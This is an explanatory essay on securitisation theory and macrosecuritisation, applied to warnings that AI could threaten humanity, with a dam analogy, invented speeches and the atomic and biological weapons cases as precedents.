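# Securitisation theory and artificial intelligence: when expert warnings become a macrosecuritising move

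## How an issue becomes a matter of security

Securitisation theory, which comes from the study of international relations, describes how an issue comes to count as a threat to survival and so to justify measures that ordinary politics would not allow. A group of researchers in Copenhagen, whom others soon labelled the Copenhagen School, developed it in the late 1980s and 1990s. Its fullest statement is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. Scholars have since applied the theory to migration, HIV/AIDS, terrorism and climate change. It is also relevant to artificial intelligence, because scientists and heads of companies have warned that AI could end human life, and such warnings may or may not lead governments to treat AI as an emergency.

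Security studies had long treated threats as facts about the world, most of them military. During the 1980s many scholars wanted to add pollution, poverty or migration to the list. Wæver, in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), objected that these reformers, like the people they criticised, assumed that security exists before anyone talks about it and that more of it is always better. The word "security" has long been associated with armies and states, so calling a polluted river a security issue frames it in terms of threat and defence and gives the state the leading role, which may be a poor way to deal with pollution.

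### Speaking as acting

Wæver instead looked at what people do when they use the word "security". The idea comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that some sentences perform an action. Someone who says "I promise to pay you back" creates an obligation that did not exist before. Betting and naming a ship work the same way. For Wæver, so does speaking of security, where "the utterance itself is the act". A minister who calls a development a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it.

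Austin separated three aspects of a speech act, a distinction that Vuori builds on in *Chinese Macrosecuritization* (2024). The locutionary act is saying something with a meaning. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in saying it, such as warning or promising. It works by convention, so a promise binds the speaker even if the hearer ignores it. The perlocutionary act is the effect on the hearer, such as fright or persuasion. No convention guarantees this effect, so a speech meant to persuade can fail. Much of the later disagreement among securitisation scholars is over whether securitisation is more like an illocutionary or a perlocutionary act.

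A security claim has force because it concerns survival. Wæver argues that if a state ceases to exist as a sovereign unit, every other question becomes irrelevant, so a threat of that kind takes priority. This reasoning follows the pattern of war, in which each side uses everything it has, and speakers can apply it to economic or political dangers. Vuori dates the power of security language to the early and middle twentieth century, when "national security" came into vogue and older appeals to "national interest" and "necessity" became less effective.

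A speaker who invokes survival also takes a risk, because the claim may fail. Wæver's main example is the collapse of communist rule in Eastern Europe, which he reads as the failure of a speech act. For decades the communist governments there could label unrest a threat to the state and suppress it, with Soviet tanks if necessary. This required a core of officials who still believed in the order they were defending, or at least acted as if they did. In 1989 nobody inside the elite wanted to step forward and call the country to order.

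### The parts of the model, and a leaking dam

Securitisation theory was built for states, but its parts are easier to see in a smaller case. Suppose an old dam stands above a town and water is seeping through its wall. The mayor says on local radio that the dam is about to give way, and that the town will be lost unless everyone is out of the valley by tonight. She asks the town council for power to order people from their homes, close the roads and take over private buses.

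The mayor is the *securitising actor*, the one who declares that something faces a threat to its existence. The engineer who found the leak may have made a similar speech to her that morning to get it onto her agenda. Vuori argued in 2008 that people without official power can use the language of security to push an issue onto the agenda of those who have it, provided they have enough standing to be heard. Vuori's four other uses of this language are to justify future measures, justify past ones, deter an opponent and control subordinates.

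The town is the *referent object*, the thing whose survival is at stake and which has an accepted claim to survive. The car park by the river would not qualify, because it has no such claim. In most studies the referent object is a state or a nation, but some speakers name something larger, up to all of humanity.

The failing dam is the *threat*, though it fits the early form of the theory slightly awkwardly. Wæver wrote that security has traditionally concerned a contest of wills, in which one party tries to force another to submit, whereas environmental harms are mostly unintended. Lack of intent doesn't make these harms less serious, but it does make the language of security harder for a mayor to apply to old concrete than to saboteurs.

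The *audience* consists of those whose acceptance she needs, here mainly the council. She wants *extraordinary measures* from them, meaning actions that the normal rules forbid. The line between normal and extraordinary is not always obvious, because democracies seldom suspend the law outright. Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or ordinary emergency measures*, therefore counts a democratic state's measure as exceptional if the state passes new laws to deal with the threat, grants emergency powers, or uses its existing security forces and emergency legislation on a problem they have not handled before. Forced evacuation under a special council order would meet this standard, but sending out the usual repair crew would not.

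The Copenhagen School calls the circumstances that make acceptance more likely *facilitating conditions*. McDonald (2008), in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, summarises them as the form of the act, the position of the speaker and the historical resonance of the threat. The mayor's broadcast has the right form, since it names a danger, a deadline and a way out. She holds an office that people expect to issue warnings. If the valley has flooded within living memory, she hardly needs to explain the danger. McDonald objects that these conditions are only a list and do not explain why a community accepts one account of danger but not another that is equally well put.

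The remaining category is *functional actors*, which the 1998 book describes as people or bodies that influence decisions about security without being the referent object or the one raising the alarm. This category is the weakest part of the model. Floyd returned to it some twenty years later in *Securitisation and the function of functional actors*. Buzan had told Floyd that the three men "pulled out of the air" the term while writing. Most of their examples turned out to belong in other categories. A polluting firm is a source of the threat, and an arms manufacturer that talks up a danger is asking someone else to securitise. On Floyd's account, the remaining role of functional actors is to support or oppose a securitisation on behalf of other people. In the valley, a company that neglected its dam would be part of the threat. An engineer from the next county who tells the council that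 the wall is sound would be a functional actor, and might influence the decision more than anyone else.

### The move and the acceptance

When the mayor finishes her broadcast, she has made a *securitising move* but has not yet securitised anything. In a passage that Floyd quotes, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde write that an issue is securitised "only if and when the audience accepts it as such". They add that acceptance need not come from free and equal discussion, since every order rests on coercion as well as consent, but the speaker must argue the case to some degree.

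This was a change from Wæver's first version, in which elites decided what counted as security and the utterance itself securitised the issue. McDonald sees a shift of emphasis between 1995 and 1998, or perhaps an unresolved contradiction. If speaking security is like promising, it should take effect once the right person says the right words, but if it depends on agreement, those words are only a proposal. Thierry Balzacq pressed this objection in 2005 and sided with the view that agreement is needed, treating securitisation as a strategic attempt to persuade particular listeners in a particular setting.

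In their review of the field, *'Securitization' revisited* (2016), Balzacq, Sarah Léonard and Jan Ruzicka call the audience one of the least developed concepts in the original theory. Under the 1998 book's account, an argument only had to gain "enough resonance" to make emergency measures defensible, and the book gave no way of measuring resonance. Later scholars have tried to divide the audience up. Mark Salter distinguishes popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, in which different kinds of argument are convincing. A graph of seepage rates that would convince engineers may not persuade anyone at a public meeting. Léonard and Christian Kaunert thought this left the settings too separate, and used the political scientist John Kingdon's model of policy-making to trace how one audience's response affects another's.

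Paul Roe's distinction between moral and formal support has proved more useful in practice. Moral support means that listeners think the speaker is right. Formal support is a mandate, such as a parliamentary vote, without which the measures cannot go ahead. Roe's case is the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Tony Blair, then prime minister, did not win over the public but won the vote in Parliament, and the invasion followed. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka therefore advise scholars to look for the "enabling audience", the one that ultimately empowers someone to act.

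The opposite of the Iraq case can also happen. Vuori observes that the leader of a social movement or an opposition party may convince thousands of people that an issue is a matter of security without changing its official status. By status, Vuori means a set of rights and duties: who may now give orders, who must obey, and which rules no longer apply. Suppose the engineer, ignored by the mayor, collects ten thousand signatures, and the whole valley comes to believe that the dam will fail. The police still cannot order any family to leave until the council votes. Polls and petitions measure moral support, but the people who sign often cannot grant the powers. A count of signatures is therefore poor evidence that anyone has securitised an issue, though it may be good evidence of pressure on those who could.

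Floyd would go further and drop the approving audience altogether. *Securitisation and the function of functional actors* argues that the only true audiences are the parties the speech addresses, namely those causing the threat, who are warned, and those in danger, who are promised protection. Neither has a reliable veto. During the Ebola epidemic in West Africa in 2014 and 2015, people in the affected areas strongly opposed the emergency response to the outbreak, although it was supposed to protect them. The point is fair for the people in danger but less persuasive for parliaments and councils, whose refusal can stop a measure.

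### When has a securitisation succeeded?

The theory's founders, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, were inconsistent about what makes a securitisation successful. Floyd compares passages from their 1998 book. In one, a successful securitisation has three components: an existential threat, emergency action, and effects on relations between the units involved "by breaking free of rules". One page earlier, they write that nobody has to adopt an emergency measure, as long as someone argues the existential threat effectively enough to make such a measure legitimate. A few pages later, the audience decides whether the securitisation succeeds. One way to reconcile the passages, though the book does not state it explicitly, is to recognise separate stages, so that an issue is securitised once the audience accepts the threat and the securitisation succeeds once somebody takes extraordinary measures.

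Salter sets a stricter test than legitimacy. He requires public debate, acceptance of both the threat and the remedy, and new or emergency powers for the securitising actor. Continuing an existing policy is not enough. Roe showed in 2012 that ordinary institutions can also meet a demanding standard, since a parliament that fast-tracks a bill is still legislating, but not in its usual way.

Floyd objects that scholars set all such thresholds. If security is whatever people make of it, as the Copenhagen School maintains, academics should not tell a government that its security policy was too ordinary to count as securitisation. Floyd instead proposes that an issue is securitised when a securitising actor identifies a threat that justifies a response, the actor or someone acting on their instructions then changes their behaviour, and the actor justifies the change by pointing to the threat.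 This test requires neither an approving audience nor an existential threat.

These differences are not just verbal. Two possible endings to the story of the dam come out differently depending on the test.

| Test of success | The council accepts the warning but only has the wall repaired from the ordinary budget | The council votes emergency powers, and nobody uses them |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance by the audience | Yes | Yes |
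| Emergency action that breaks rules (the strict reading of the 1998 book) | No | No |
| New or emergency powers (Salter) | No | Yes |
| Changed behaviour, justified by the threat (Floyd) | Yes, if the mayor defends the repairs as the answer to the threat | No, unless the vote itself counts as changed behaviour |

Floyd's version fits how democracies usually behave. But if repairs paid for from the ordinary budget can be a securitisation, it becomes hard to distinguish securitisation from any other policy that a politician defends by mentioning a danger. Wæver raised a similar problem with Jef Huysmans, another critic of the insistence on exceptional measures, asking how an observer can know that something is security at all without a fixed form to look for. Floyd seems to recognise the problem. In a later *Symposium introduction* on the ethics of securitisation, the cases that matter most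 involve conduct that most reasonable people would ordinarily find unacceptable, which is close to the old threshold.

These tests do not depend on whether the measures worked. Vuori notes that a speech act can succeed completely and the politics that follow can still go badly. For example, the council may grant every power the mayor wants, and people may still die in the crush on the valley road.

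### Other ways to treat the same danger

Most dangers never become emergencies. They are usually *politicised*, meaning that they become matters of public policy, which people debate and weigh against other things they want. Floyd uses a stricter definition in *When is securitization morally required* (2024), where discussion in a committee is not enough and an issue counts as politicised only once concrete, ordinary measures are in place.

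In 2012 Olaf Corry proposed another category, *riskification*. A securitising speaker points to an existential threat, usually an outside enemy, to be defeated or blocked. A speaker who riskifies points instead to conditions that make harm possible, and asks for lasting programmes that leave the referent object less vulnerable and better able to govern itself. The idea drew partly on climate policy, where governments that spoke of catastrophe mostly responded with targets and regulation. Floyd rejects the category for the same reason she rejects Salter's threshold, which is that it lets the analyst decide whether officials are "doing" risk or security, whatever the officials themselves think. Her objection is a reason to check how officials describe their own measures, but it hardly shows that the two kinds of speech are the same, since they ask for noticeably different things.

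*Desecuritisation* ends the emergency treatment of an issue or prevents it. Vuori reports three routes that Wæver described: not talking about the issue in terms of security, keeping the response to a threat from setting off a spiral of counter-threats, and moving the issue back into normal politics. Détente in Europe is the classic example. West German governments in the 1970s accepted the existing borders and regimes in the East so that those regimes would have fewer excuses to treat every contact with the West as an attack. Lene Hansen later pointed out that an issue can also leave the security agenda because another threat has replaced it or because the people concerned can no longer make themselves heard, so desecuritisation is not always an improvement.

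Applied to the dam, the four treatments would sound something like this.

| Treatment | What the mayor might say | What she is asking for |
|---|---|---|
| Politicisation | "The dam needs work, and the council must decide whether that comes before the new school." | A debate and a budget vote |
| Riskification | "Dams of this age sometimes fail. We need yearly inspections, a bigger spillway and no more houses on the valley floor." | Permanent rules and precautions |
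| Securitisation | "The dam is going, and the town with it, unless everyone leaves tonight." | Powers that the normal rules withhold |
| Desecuritisation | "The wall is holding. The evacuation order ends today, and the works committee will take it from here." | A return to ordinary procedure |

The facts about the concrete could be nearly identical in the first three rows. Wæver preferred "less security, more politics" because he thought emergencies close off argument and strengthen whoever is already in charge, though he did not rule out securitisation entirely. Others, including Floyd, reply that desecuritisation is not automatically better, and some prefer the language of risk to either.

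### Whether the threat is real

If the mayor claimed that the dam would burst, the council accepted the claim and the police cleared the valley, then a securitisation took place, even if inspectors later find that the seepage came from a broken pipe. Threats "do not come with labels", as Vuori puts it. People have to do political work before a danger acquires the status of a security issue, and the theory describes that work. Whether the danger is real is a separate question. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka open with a case that shows the value of keeping the two apart. George W. Bush persuaded a majority of Americans that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction ready for use, and their acceptance of the claim had consequences even though the weapons did not exist.

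Setting aside whether a threat is real is convenient where experts disagree about a danger, because a scholar can trace who said what to whom without first settling the science. Critics think the drawbacks outweigh this convenience. Vuori cites two Chinese scholars, Yu and Xie, who warned in 2015 that such studies may overlook actual threats as well as help to create enemies that do not exist. Floyd raises a moral difficulty. *When is securitization morally required* argues that a duty to securitise arises only after less harmful options have been tried and have demonstrably failed, and applying that rule requires a view on how dangerous the thing is. BISA's *Author meets critics* (2024), a panel on Floyd's book *The Duty to Secure*, discussed whether states must use emergency measures against "real/objective existential threats", a category the original theory does not need.

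The gap matters most when a warning goes unheeded. A scholar using only the theory can report that the engineer made a securitising move and that the council did not accept it, but needs evidence about the dam to say that the council was wrong.

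## What makes a warning a macrosecuritising move

The mayor in the valley could take her warning to a council with the power to act on it, but someone who warns that all of humanity is in danger has no such council. Partly for this reason, the Copenhagen School paid little attention to dangers on that scale until Buzan and Wæver took up the problem in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009). They called it *macrosecuritisation* when people securitise on behalf of something larger than a state, such as a civilisation, a world order or the human species.

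### Why humanity finds few audiences

The theory had concentrated on what Buzan and Wæver call the middle level of world politics, where states and similar groups treat one another as friends or enemies. They argue that most securitisation happens there because such groups can easily present each other as threats, while speakers who appeal to the security of individuals or of the whole world have trouble finding an audience. A government that warns of a foreign enemy has an army and addresses people who already see themselves as a group. Humanity as a whole has no foreign enemy or army, and most people think of themselves as Danes, Muslims or farmers long before they think of themselves as members of a species.

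Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations who died in 2023, argued that because no world body has the authority to "speak" and "do security" for humanity, the great powers together decide what becomes of a warning made on its behalf. He had just finished a doctoral dissertation on the subject, and its abstract appears in the obituary *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) reaches a related conclusion from the cases of nuclear weapons and climate change. Policy makers working within a system of states tend to "eternalize" threats to everyone, which suggests that they come to see such threats as a permanent condition to live with.

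### Three scales

Buzan and Wæver place securitisations along three dimensions. They concede that nobody can strictly measure any of these, but they treat each as a scale on which a scholar can roughly locate a given case.

One scale is the level of the referent object, which runs from individuals through groups, states and civilisations to the international system and the globe. Macrosecuritisation begins above the nation and the region. Humanity is therefore the largest possible referent object, but "the free world" and "socialism" also qualify.

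Another scale is the range of sectors the threat covers, such as the military, the economy and the environment. Vuori divides this scale into niche, partial and inclusive. The Cold War was inclusive, since governments on both sides saw threats in trade unions and universities as well as in missile silos. Maritime piracy, which other scholars have since proposed as a macrosecuritisation, would fall near the niche end.

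The third scale is how far the relevant audiences accept the claim. Vuori treats acceptance as a measure of a macrosecuritisation's success, whereas the other two scales help define what counts as one. This only partly fits the distinction between a move and its acceptance, because a claim that hardly anyone adopts cannot organise other people's security policies, as macrosecuritisations are supposed to do. A claim can therefore be a macrosecuritising *move* without any acceptance, but it needs a good deal of acceptance to become a macrosecuritisation.

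### Four ways of speaking for everyone

A speaker who appeals beyond the nation has to say why other nations should care. Buzan and Wæver distinguish four kinds of universal claim that can provide a reason, and Vuori supplies examples of each. An *inclusive* universalism is a belief about the best way for all people to live, such as Marxism or Christianity, which its followers defend against whoever stands in the way. An *exclusive* universalism gives one group superior rights over the rest, as Nazism and imperial Japan's doctrine for Asia did. An *existing order* universalism defends institutions that all states share, such as sovereignty, against those who would undermine them. A *physical threat* universalism concerns a danger to people's lives everywhere or to the planet, such as nuclear war, climate change or a pandemic.

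Beliefs that claim to hold for everyone can divide even the people who share them. In a footnote, Buzan and Wæver observe that liberal democracies readily see one another as similar, while fascist states do not because each puts its own nation first. They add that a communist state tends to regard itself as the only true representative of communism. The split between China and the Soviet Union, during a supposedly worldwide struggle between two camps, supports their point about communism.

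A warning that AI could kill everyone is a physical-threat claim. It does not need a human enemy, which may make cooperation easier to propose but also deprives the speaker of the most familiar way to rouse an audience. The argument that the free world must master a technology first, for the good of all, is an inclusive claim. In practice, it can be hard to distinguish from an ordinary national security claim, since the same armies and budgets would serve both.

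### Constellations

Securitisations rarely occur alone, because one government's emergency gives its neighbour a reason to declare another, and a large danger makes smaller ones seem more important. In *Afterword*, an essay on the politics of the Arctic, Wæver (2017) uses the term *security constellation* for the pattern formed when securitisations interlock and become the setting for further ones. For example, climate change is high on the Arctic agenda, and Wæver thinks this is probably because of its importance in world politics, since local politics alone might not have put it there. As a result, Indigenous organisations in the region have gained a stronger international voice.

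A constellation can also include possible securitising moves that nobody has made. Governments that cooperate often consider each other's red lines, because they know that a partner who feels pushed too far may declare an emergency and stop observing the rules. Wæver compares this to classical diplomacy.

A macrosecuritisation creates a hierarchy within a constellation. During the Cold War, governments sorted many local disputes by which camp they helped. Vuori gives the example of Indonesia, where the authorities under President Suharto already spoke of "bad elements" who threatened society and could extend the phrase to socialists. Jacobsen, Wæver and Gad, in *Greenland in Arctic Security*, trace how the confrontation between NATO and the Warsaw Pact cascaded through other levels and sectors, down to a forced relocation in Greenland.

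After the attacks of September 2001, the United States tried to organise world politics around terrorism in a similar way. Buzan (2006) asked whether the "global war on terrorism" would be the new Cold War. This looked possible at first, because allies, competitors and even some enemies of the United States adopted its account of the danger. China's government, which had treated unrest in Xinjiang as counter-revolution and separatism, began to call it terrorism. Vuori calls this a vertical link, in which a local matter gains worldwide significance. Links can also run sideways, as when officials let unease about terrorism spread to migration without arguing that the two are connected.

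The war on terror never achieved the dominance of the Cold War. In Indonesia, its message did not take hold as the Cold War's had, even though its promoters again adapted it to local traditions. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq then exposed the limits of American power. An opponent can also exploit a universal claim. Buzan and Wæver note that George W. Bush once called the campaign a "crusade" and quickly backed away from the word, but Osama bin Laden went on to cite it at least five times.

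Both examples suggest that smaller actors join a large securitisation when it benefits them, for instance by justifying what they already wanted to do. A warning meant to persuade everyone to exercise restraint offers fewer such benefits.

### Climate change, on every agenda and seldom an emergency

Buzan and Wæver named climate change as a possible macrosecuritisation alongside the Cold War, the war on terror and the campaign against nuclear weapons. Climate change has most of the features of one. The danger is physical and worldwide, and people of the highest standing describe it in terms of survival. E-International Relations' *A Well-Intentioned Curse?* quotes the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, telling governments in 2022 that "we are in the fight of our lives" and speaking of a "collective suicide pact".

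Governments have mostly responded to climate change with conferences, targets, subsidies and taxes. Vuori therefore says that for a long time they *macropoliticised* the climate, meaning they made it a standing issue of world politics without treating it as an emergency. The language has grown more apocalyptic, but most proposed measures have stayed within regular politics. In China, for instance, the environment has risen high on the official agenda, yet the leadership treats climate change more as a matter of international negotiation than of national security. Chris Methmann and Delf Rothe, whom Vuori cites, found that the climate debate mixes ideas of security and risk, so that talk of catastrophe often serves to justify risk management programmes.

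The comparison with climate change shows that a warning can receive attention without leading to emergency measures. Few subjects occupy more diplomats than climate change. Whether the lack of emergency measures counts as a failure depends on whether ordinary measures could be enough. Someone who thinks carbon taxes would suffice if states set them high enough will blame weak policy, not the lack of emergency measures.

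The largest referent object may not always be the most persuasive. Campaigners against nuclear weapons spent decades warning of the end of civilisation. In the 2010s a "humanitarian initiative" focused instead on what the weapons do to human beings, and this led to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Vuori concludes that the more modest argument appears to have been more effective. But no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty, so the argument was effective mainly with governments that had no nuclear weapons to give up.

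### Emergencies with and without legal force

As Vuori points out, most states have legislation for national emergencies, so a government that declares one usually gains powers immediately. An international declaration of a climate emergency recognises a danger and stresses its seriousness, but it gives officials no new powers. Vuori sees the World Health Organization's pandemic declarations as a possible exception. The UN Security Council can also bind states, though any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution.

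A global warning has to be accepted by each national government separately, and the measures needed are often unwelcome. National emergencies tend to increase a state's powers, but states may have to accept limits to deal with a danger that no country can remove alone. Some opponents of nuclear weapons even said that states would have to give up part of their sovereignty.

No law lays down who may declare humanity in danger, so scientists and campaigners outside government can try. Atomic scientists have done so since the 1940s with the Doomsday Clock, a drawing of a clock face whose hands they move towards midnight when they judge that the danger is growing. But Vuori warns that talk of global security can lend moral weight to claims that are really quite narrow, because it often has no visible author and is presented as serving no particular interest. A minister who invokes national security,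 by contrast, openly speaks for one country.

### Sears's definition of failure

Sears needed a way to describe a failed warning on behalf of humanity, which was difficult with the original theory. The dissertation defines *macrosecuritisation failure* as a process that involves a speaker, a claim, a remedy and an inadequate response.

The speaker must be "an actor with a reasonable claim to speak with legitimacy on an issue". If governments ignore a street preacher, that is not a failed macrosecuritisation in Sears's sense, because the preacher has no such claim. The speaker does not need power, however, so a dam engineer qualifies as well as a mayor. Scholars must judge which experts have a "reasonable" claim, which is awkward when experts disagree.

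A macrosecuritising move requires a speaker who frames a danger "as an existential threat to humanity". If nobody warns of a real danger, that may be a disaster, but it is not a macrosecuritisation failure. Opposing the dangerous thing is not enough either. Vuori found that China's leaders call for the abolition of nuclear weapons without arguing that the weapons physically threaten humanity, so they have made no macrosecuritising move that could fail.

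The speaker also "offers hope for survival by taking extraordinary action". This excludes people who predict certain doom, because they call for no action, and people who think the ordinary authorities have the threat under control.

Then the warning "fails to catalyze a response by states". Sears does not count petitions, marches or company promises as the response, although these may influence governments. Read literally, the clause has the odd implication that a warning would still have failed to catalyse a response if states removed the danger for reasons of their own.

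Finally, the response has to be "sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger and ensure the security of humankind". This clause is the most demanding and the least clear. Reducing a danger is much easier than ensuring the security of humankind, and a treaty that halved the risk of nuclear war would do only the first. Applying the clause requires a view on how large the danger is, a question the Copenhagen School deliberately leaves aside.

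Sears accepted that cost because the purpose was practical as well as descriptive. In an earlier article, *Existential security* (2020), Sears sought a new basis for security policy, with humankind as the referent object, mutual restraint and resilience among the means, and states and global institutions as the main actors. Hobson and Corry (2023), in an article also called *Existential security*, observe that Sears adopts the Copenhagen School's grammar but presents security as largely attainable and desirable. Wæver, who distrusted emergencies, would be much less comfortable with that view.

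The definition also sets no deadline for success. When a danger develops slowly, governments can always reply that they are still working on it. If a warning is only two or three years old, it is safer to say that the warning has not succeeded yet.

### Six questions

Sears's definition covers both cases where governments reject a warning and cases where they accept it but do too little. The following questions distinguish these outcomes, and also distinguish a macrosecuritising move from a mere warning.

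1. Does someone claim a threat to survival?
2. Is humanity the referent object?
3. Does the speaker propose extraordinary measures and a way out?
4. Does a speaker with standing address an audience able to grant those measures?
5. Does that audience accept the claim?
6. Do states reorder their policies and act sufficiently?

The list is this report's own, but it draws on several authors, probably none of whom would accept all of it. A warning is a macrosecuritising move if the answer to each of the first four questions is yes. The answers to the last two determine whether the move succeeds.

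The question about survival comes from the 1998 book by Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde. It guards against counting almost any mention of danger as securitisation, a habit Vuori criticises in other scholars. Floyd, whose own test does not require an existential threat, would drop the question. According to *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of a 2026 study of the atomic bomb, "existential threat" can mean either something that endangers the future of all humanity or something that requires extraordinary measures. The list has a separate question about measures because a person might well believe that AI could kill everyone and still think that product-safety law is the right response.

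The question about humanity adapts Buzan and Wæver's scale of referent objects but is narrower. They count the Cold War as a macrosecuritisation, but it would fail this test because each side was defending a way of life and a bloc of states. The list follows Sears here because the warnings that matter for AI concern everyone. National and human survival can be hard to distinguish in practice. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, says the two ways of thinking are often intertwined in nuclear politics, with the national one obscuring the other. One way to tell them apart is to ask what the speaker would choose if the two conflicted, for example if a treaty made humanity safer but the speaker's own country weaker.

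The Copenhagen School's standard plot, as E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* outlines it, includes extraordinary measures and a way out, and Sears keeps both. It is harder to say which measures are extraordinary for the whole world than for one country. Floyd (2022) ties the threshold largely to harm or violence. A treaty to stop building a certain machine need not be violent, but it still counts as extraordinary on this list because rival powers would have to give up a technology that each of them wants and let foreign inspectors check compliance. A call for better testing and licences does not count, and Corry would describe it as riskification.

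#### The dispute over standing and audience

Most of the disagreement is over question 4, which combines Sears's requirement of a legitimate speaker with the "enabling audience" of Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka. In Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), the usual securitising actor is a minister, a government or another member of an elite who already has influence. But McDonald's summary of the theory treats the speaker's position as a facilitating condition, which helps a move succeed but is not part of the definition of a move. On that view, the question belongs further down the list. Vuori would at least loosen the speaker requirement to include people who hold no office. Floyd would remove the approving audience from this question and the next.

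The choice affects how one describes an open letter by eminent scientists. If question 4 is a strict requirement and the letter addresses only the general public, the scientists have not made a macrosecuritising move. If question 4 moves down the list, they have made one, though it may have failed. Question 4 stays where it is because otherwise anyone with a blog could make a macrosecuritising move. But standing can come from expertise as well as office, and a letter that calls on governments to act addresses an audience with power. When a warning fails only question 4, saying so is more informative than grouping it with vague remarks about the end of the world.

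The audience is small. In another paper, whose abstract is also in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, Sears proposed that a state is a great power if its capabilities could threaten humanity's existence. Sears compared eight leading states on nuclear war, climate change and AI, and found that only China, Russia and the United States met this standard. If that is right, anyone who wants to protect humanity has to persuade those three governments.

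#### Acceptance and action

The idea of acceptance comes from the 1998 book and from Buzan and Wæver's third scale. Acceptance is a matter of degree, since a political speech never convinces its whole audience. It can also differ between governments, as one may accept a claim that another considers a trick.

The final question is whether states reorder their policies and whether they act sufficiently. The first part follows from the idea that a macrosecuritisation ranks above other concerns. Sears added the second, which the Copenhagen School would leave out because it does not judge a securitisation by its results. The two parts need separate answers, as the war on terror shows. Governments around the world rearranged their laws, budgets and alliances, but it remains doubtful whether this dealt with terrorism.

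### Three sentences about AI

The following speakers and their words are invented.

A professor says on the radio: "A machine much cleverer than us might one day wipe out the human race."

A defence minister tells parliament, "If our rival builds that machine first, our country is finished, so the state must take over the AI companies this week."

A president tells the leaders of the other major powers, "That machine would kill people in every country, so we must all stop building it now and open every data centre to inspectors."

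| Question | The professor | The minister | The president |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat to survival? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Humanity as referent object? | Yes | No, one country | Yes |
| 3. Extraordinary measures and a way out? | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Standing, and an audience able to grant the measures? | Standing, but no request and no such audience | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Acceptance? | Nothing to accept but an opinion | Up to parliament | Up to the other leaders |
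| 6. Reordered policies and sufficient action? | Does not arise | Possibly, but for national ends | Up to the states |
| Result | A bare warning | A national securitising move | A macrosecuritising move |

The professor may be the most accurate of the three, but the first four questions don't test accuracy. The minister and the president fear the same machine, but each wants to protect the survival of a different group, so she asks for her country to build faster and he asks for everyone to stop.

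Small changes alter the result. If a student posts the president's sentence online, it no longer has the president's standing or audience, so it fails question 4. If the professor follows the bare warning by asking governments for a worldwide halt, it starts to look like a move. One person can also make both kinds of move in a single speech, calling for a global halt and for national supremacy until the halt comes. Scoring the two requests separately is then better than averaging them.

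Even the president's move could end in several ways. The other leaders might sign a statement that the danger is grave, set up an expert panel and do little else. That would be acceptance in words without much reordering, rather like climate policy. They might also wonder whether his own companies have fallen behind and would profit from a pause, and nothing in his sentence would let them rule this out.

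### Isolated warnings

Here, a warning is *isolated* if no one with power takes it up and it has no link to other security policies. Like the petition in the valley, a clip of the professor's interview could persuade millions of people and still be isolated if no government acted on it and no official connected it with defence, trade or anything else the state already protects. Climate change is not isolated, despite complaints about inaction, because governments negotiate over it constantly and link it to food supplies and rivalry in the Arctic.

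The minister's claim is unlikely to stay isolated for long, because governments already have intelligence agencies, arms budgets and export controls for dealing with rivals and can use each for a new task. Fewer institutions exist to support the president's proposal. It may gain some if another government adopts it, but officials can also act on the danger without adopting the remedy, as when a general who hears that a machine could kill everyone concludes that the enemy must not get it first.

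## Atomic energy and biological weapons as precedents

Great powers have often responded to warnings about a dangerous technology by trying to get it before their rivals do. In a dissertation, Sears examined why they sometimes respond this way and sometimes don't. In *Nathan Sears*, Belfield (2023) lists how Sears classified the cases. The great powers came to agree that extraordinary action was needed on biological weapons, the spread of nuclear weapons, and nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause. They reached no such agreement on climate change, biodiversity loss, artificial intelligence, the abolition of nuclear weapons, or international control of atomic energy.

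Sears examined atomic energy from 1942 to 1946 and biological weapons from 1968 to 1972 in detail, along with AI. The atomic case ended in failure and the biological one in a treaty, so comparing them can test the explanation for why outcomes differ.

### Fear of the weapon and fear of the rival

Sears argues that two ways of describing a danger compete inside governments. *Humanity securitisation* presents it as a threat to all humankind that calls for joint restraint, while *national securitisation* presents it as a threat to one's own state, usually from a rival, that calls for national strength. Both can start from the same facts. In 1945, an American physicist could say that atomic bombs would ruin civilisation unless nations gave up control of them, or that they would ruin the United States unless it had the most. The great powers have room to agree when humanity securitisation prevails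 among them, but when national securitisation prevails, they fear each other more than the weapon.

Sears names three conditions that influence which description prevails. One is how stable the distribution of power is. If the balance is shifting, both states may suspect that an agreement will put them at a disadvantage, the leading state by ending its lead and the other by keeping it behind.

Another condition is the power and interests of the people in each country who try to persuade its government. Scientists may want international control and generals may want more bombs, but the outcome depends on whose arguments reach the officials who decide.

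Sears's remaining condition is what political leaders themselves believe. A president who thinks a weapon could end civilisation will read a rival's proposal differently from one who thinks of the weapon as a very large explosive.

This explanation can become circular. If a scholar infers from the states' failure to cooperate that national securitisation prevailed, national securitisation cannot also explain that failure. The evidence about the three conditions therefore has to come from what people said and did before the outcome was known.

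### The scientists' warnings, 1942 to 1945

The United States began building the atomic bomb in earnest in 1942 because it feared Germany would build one first, so the project was a response to a national threat from the start. Some of the scientists soon began to worry about what would happen after the war. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes their problem as how to avoid a dangerous arms race while sharing the benefits of atomic energy widely.

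The Danish physicist Niels Bohr took this concern to Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill in 1944. He urged them to approach the Soviet Union before the bomb was ready, arguing that a secret weapon would destroy trust between the allies. The two leaders rejected the idea that September and agreed to have Bohr's activities investigated.

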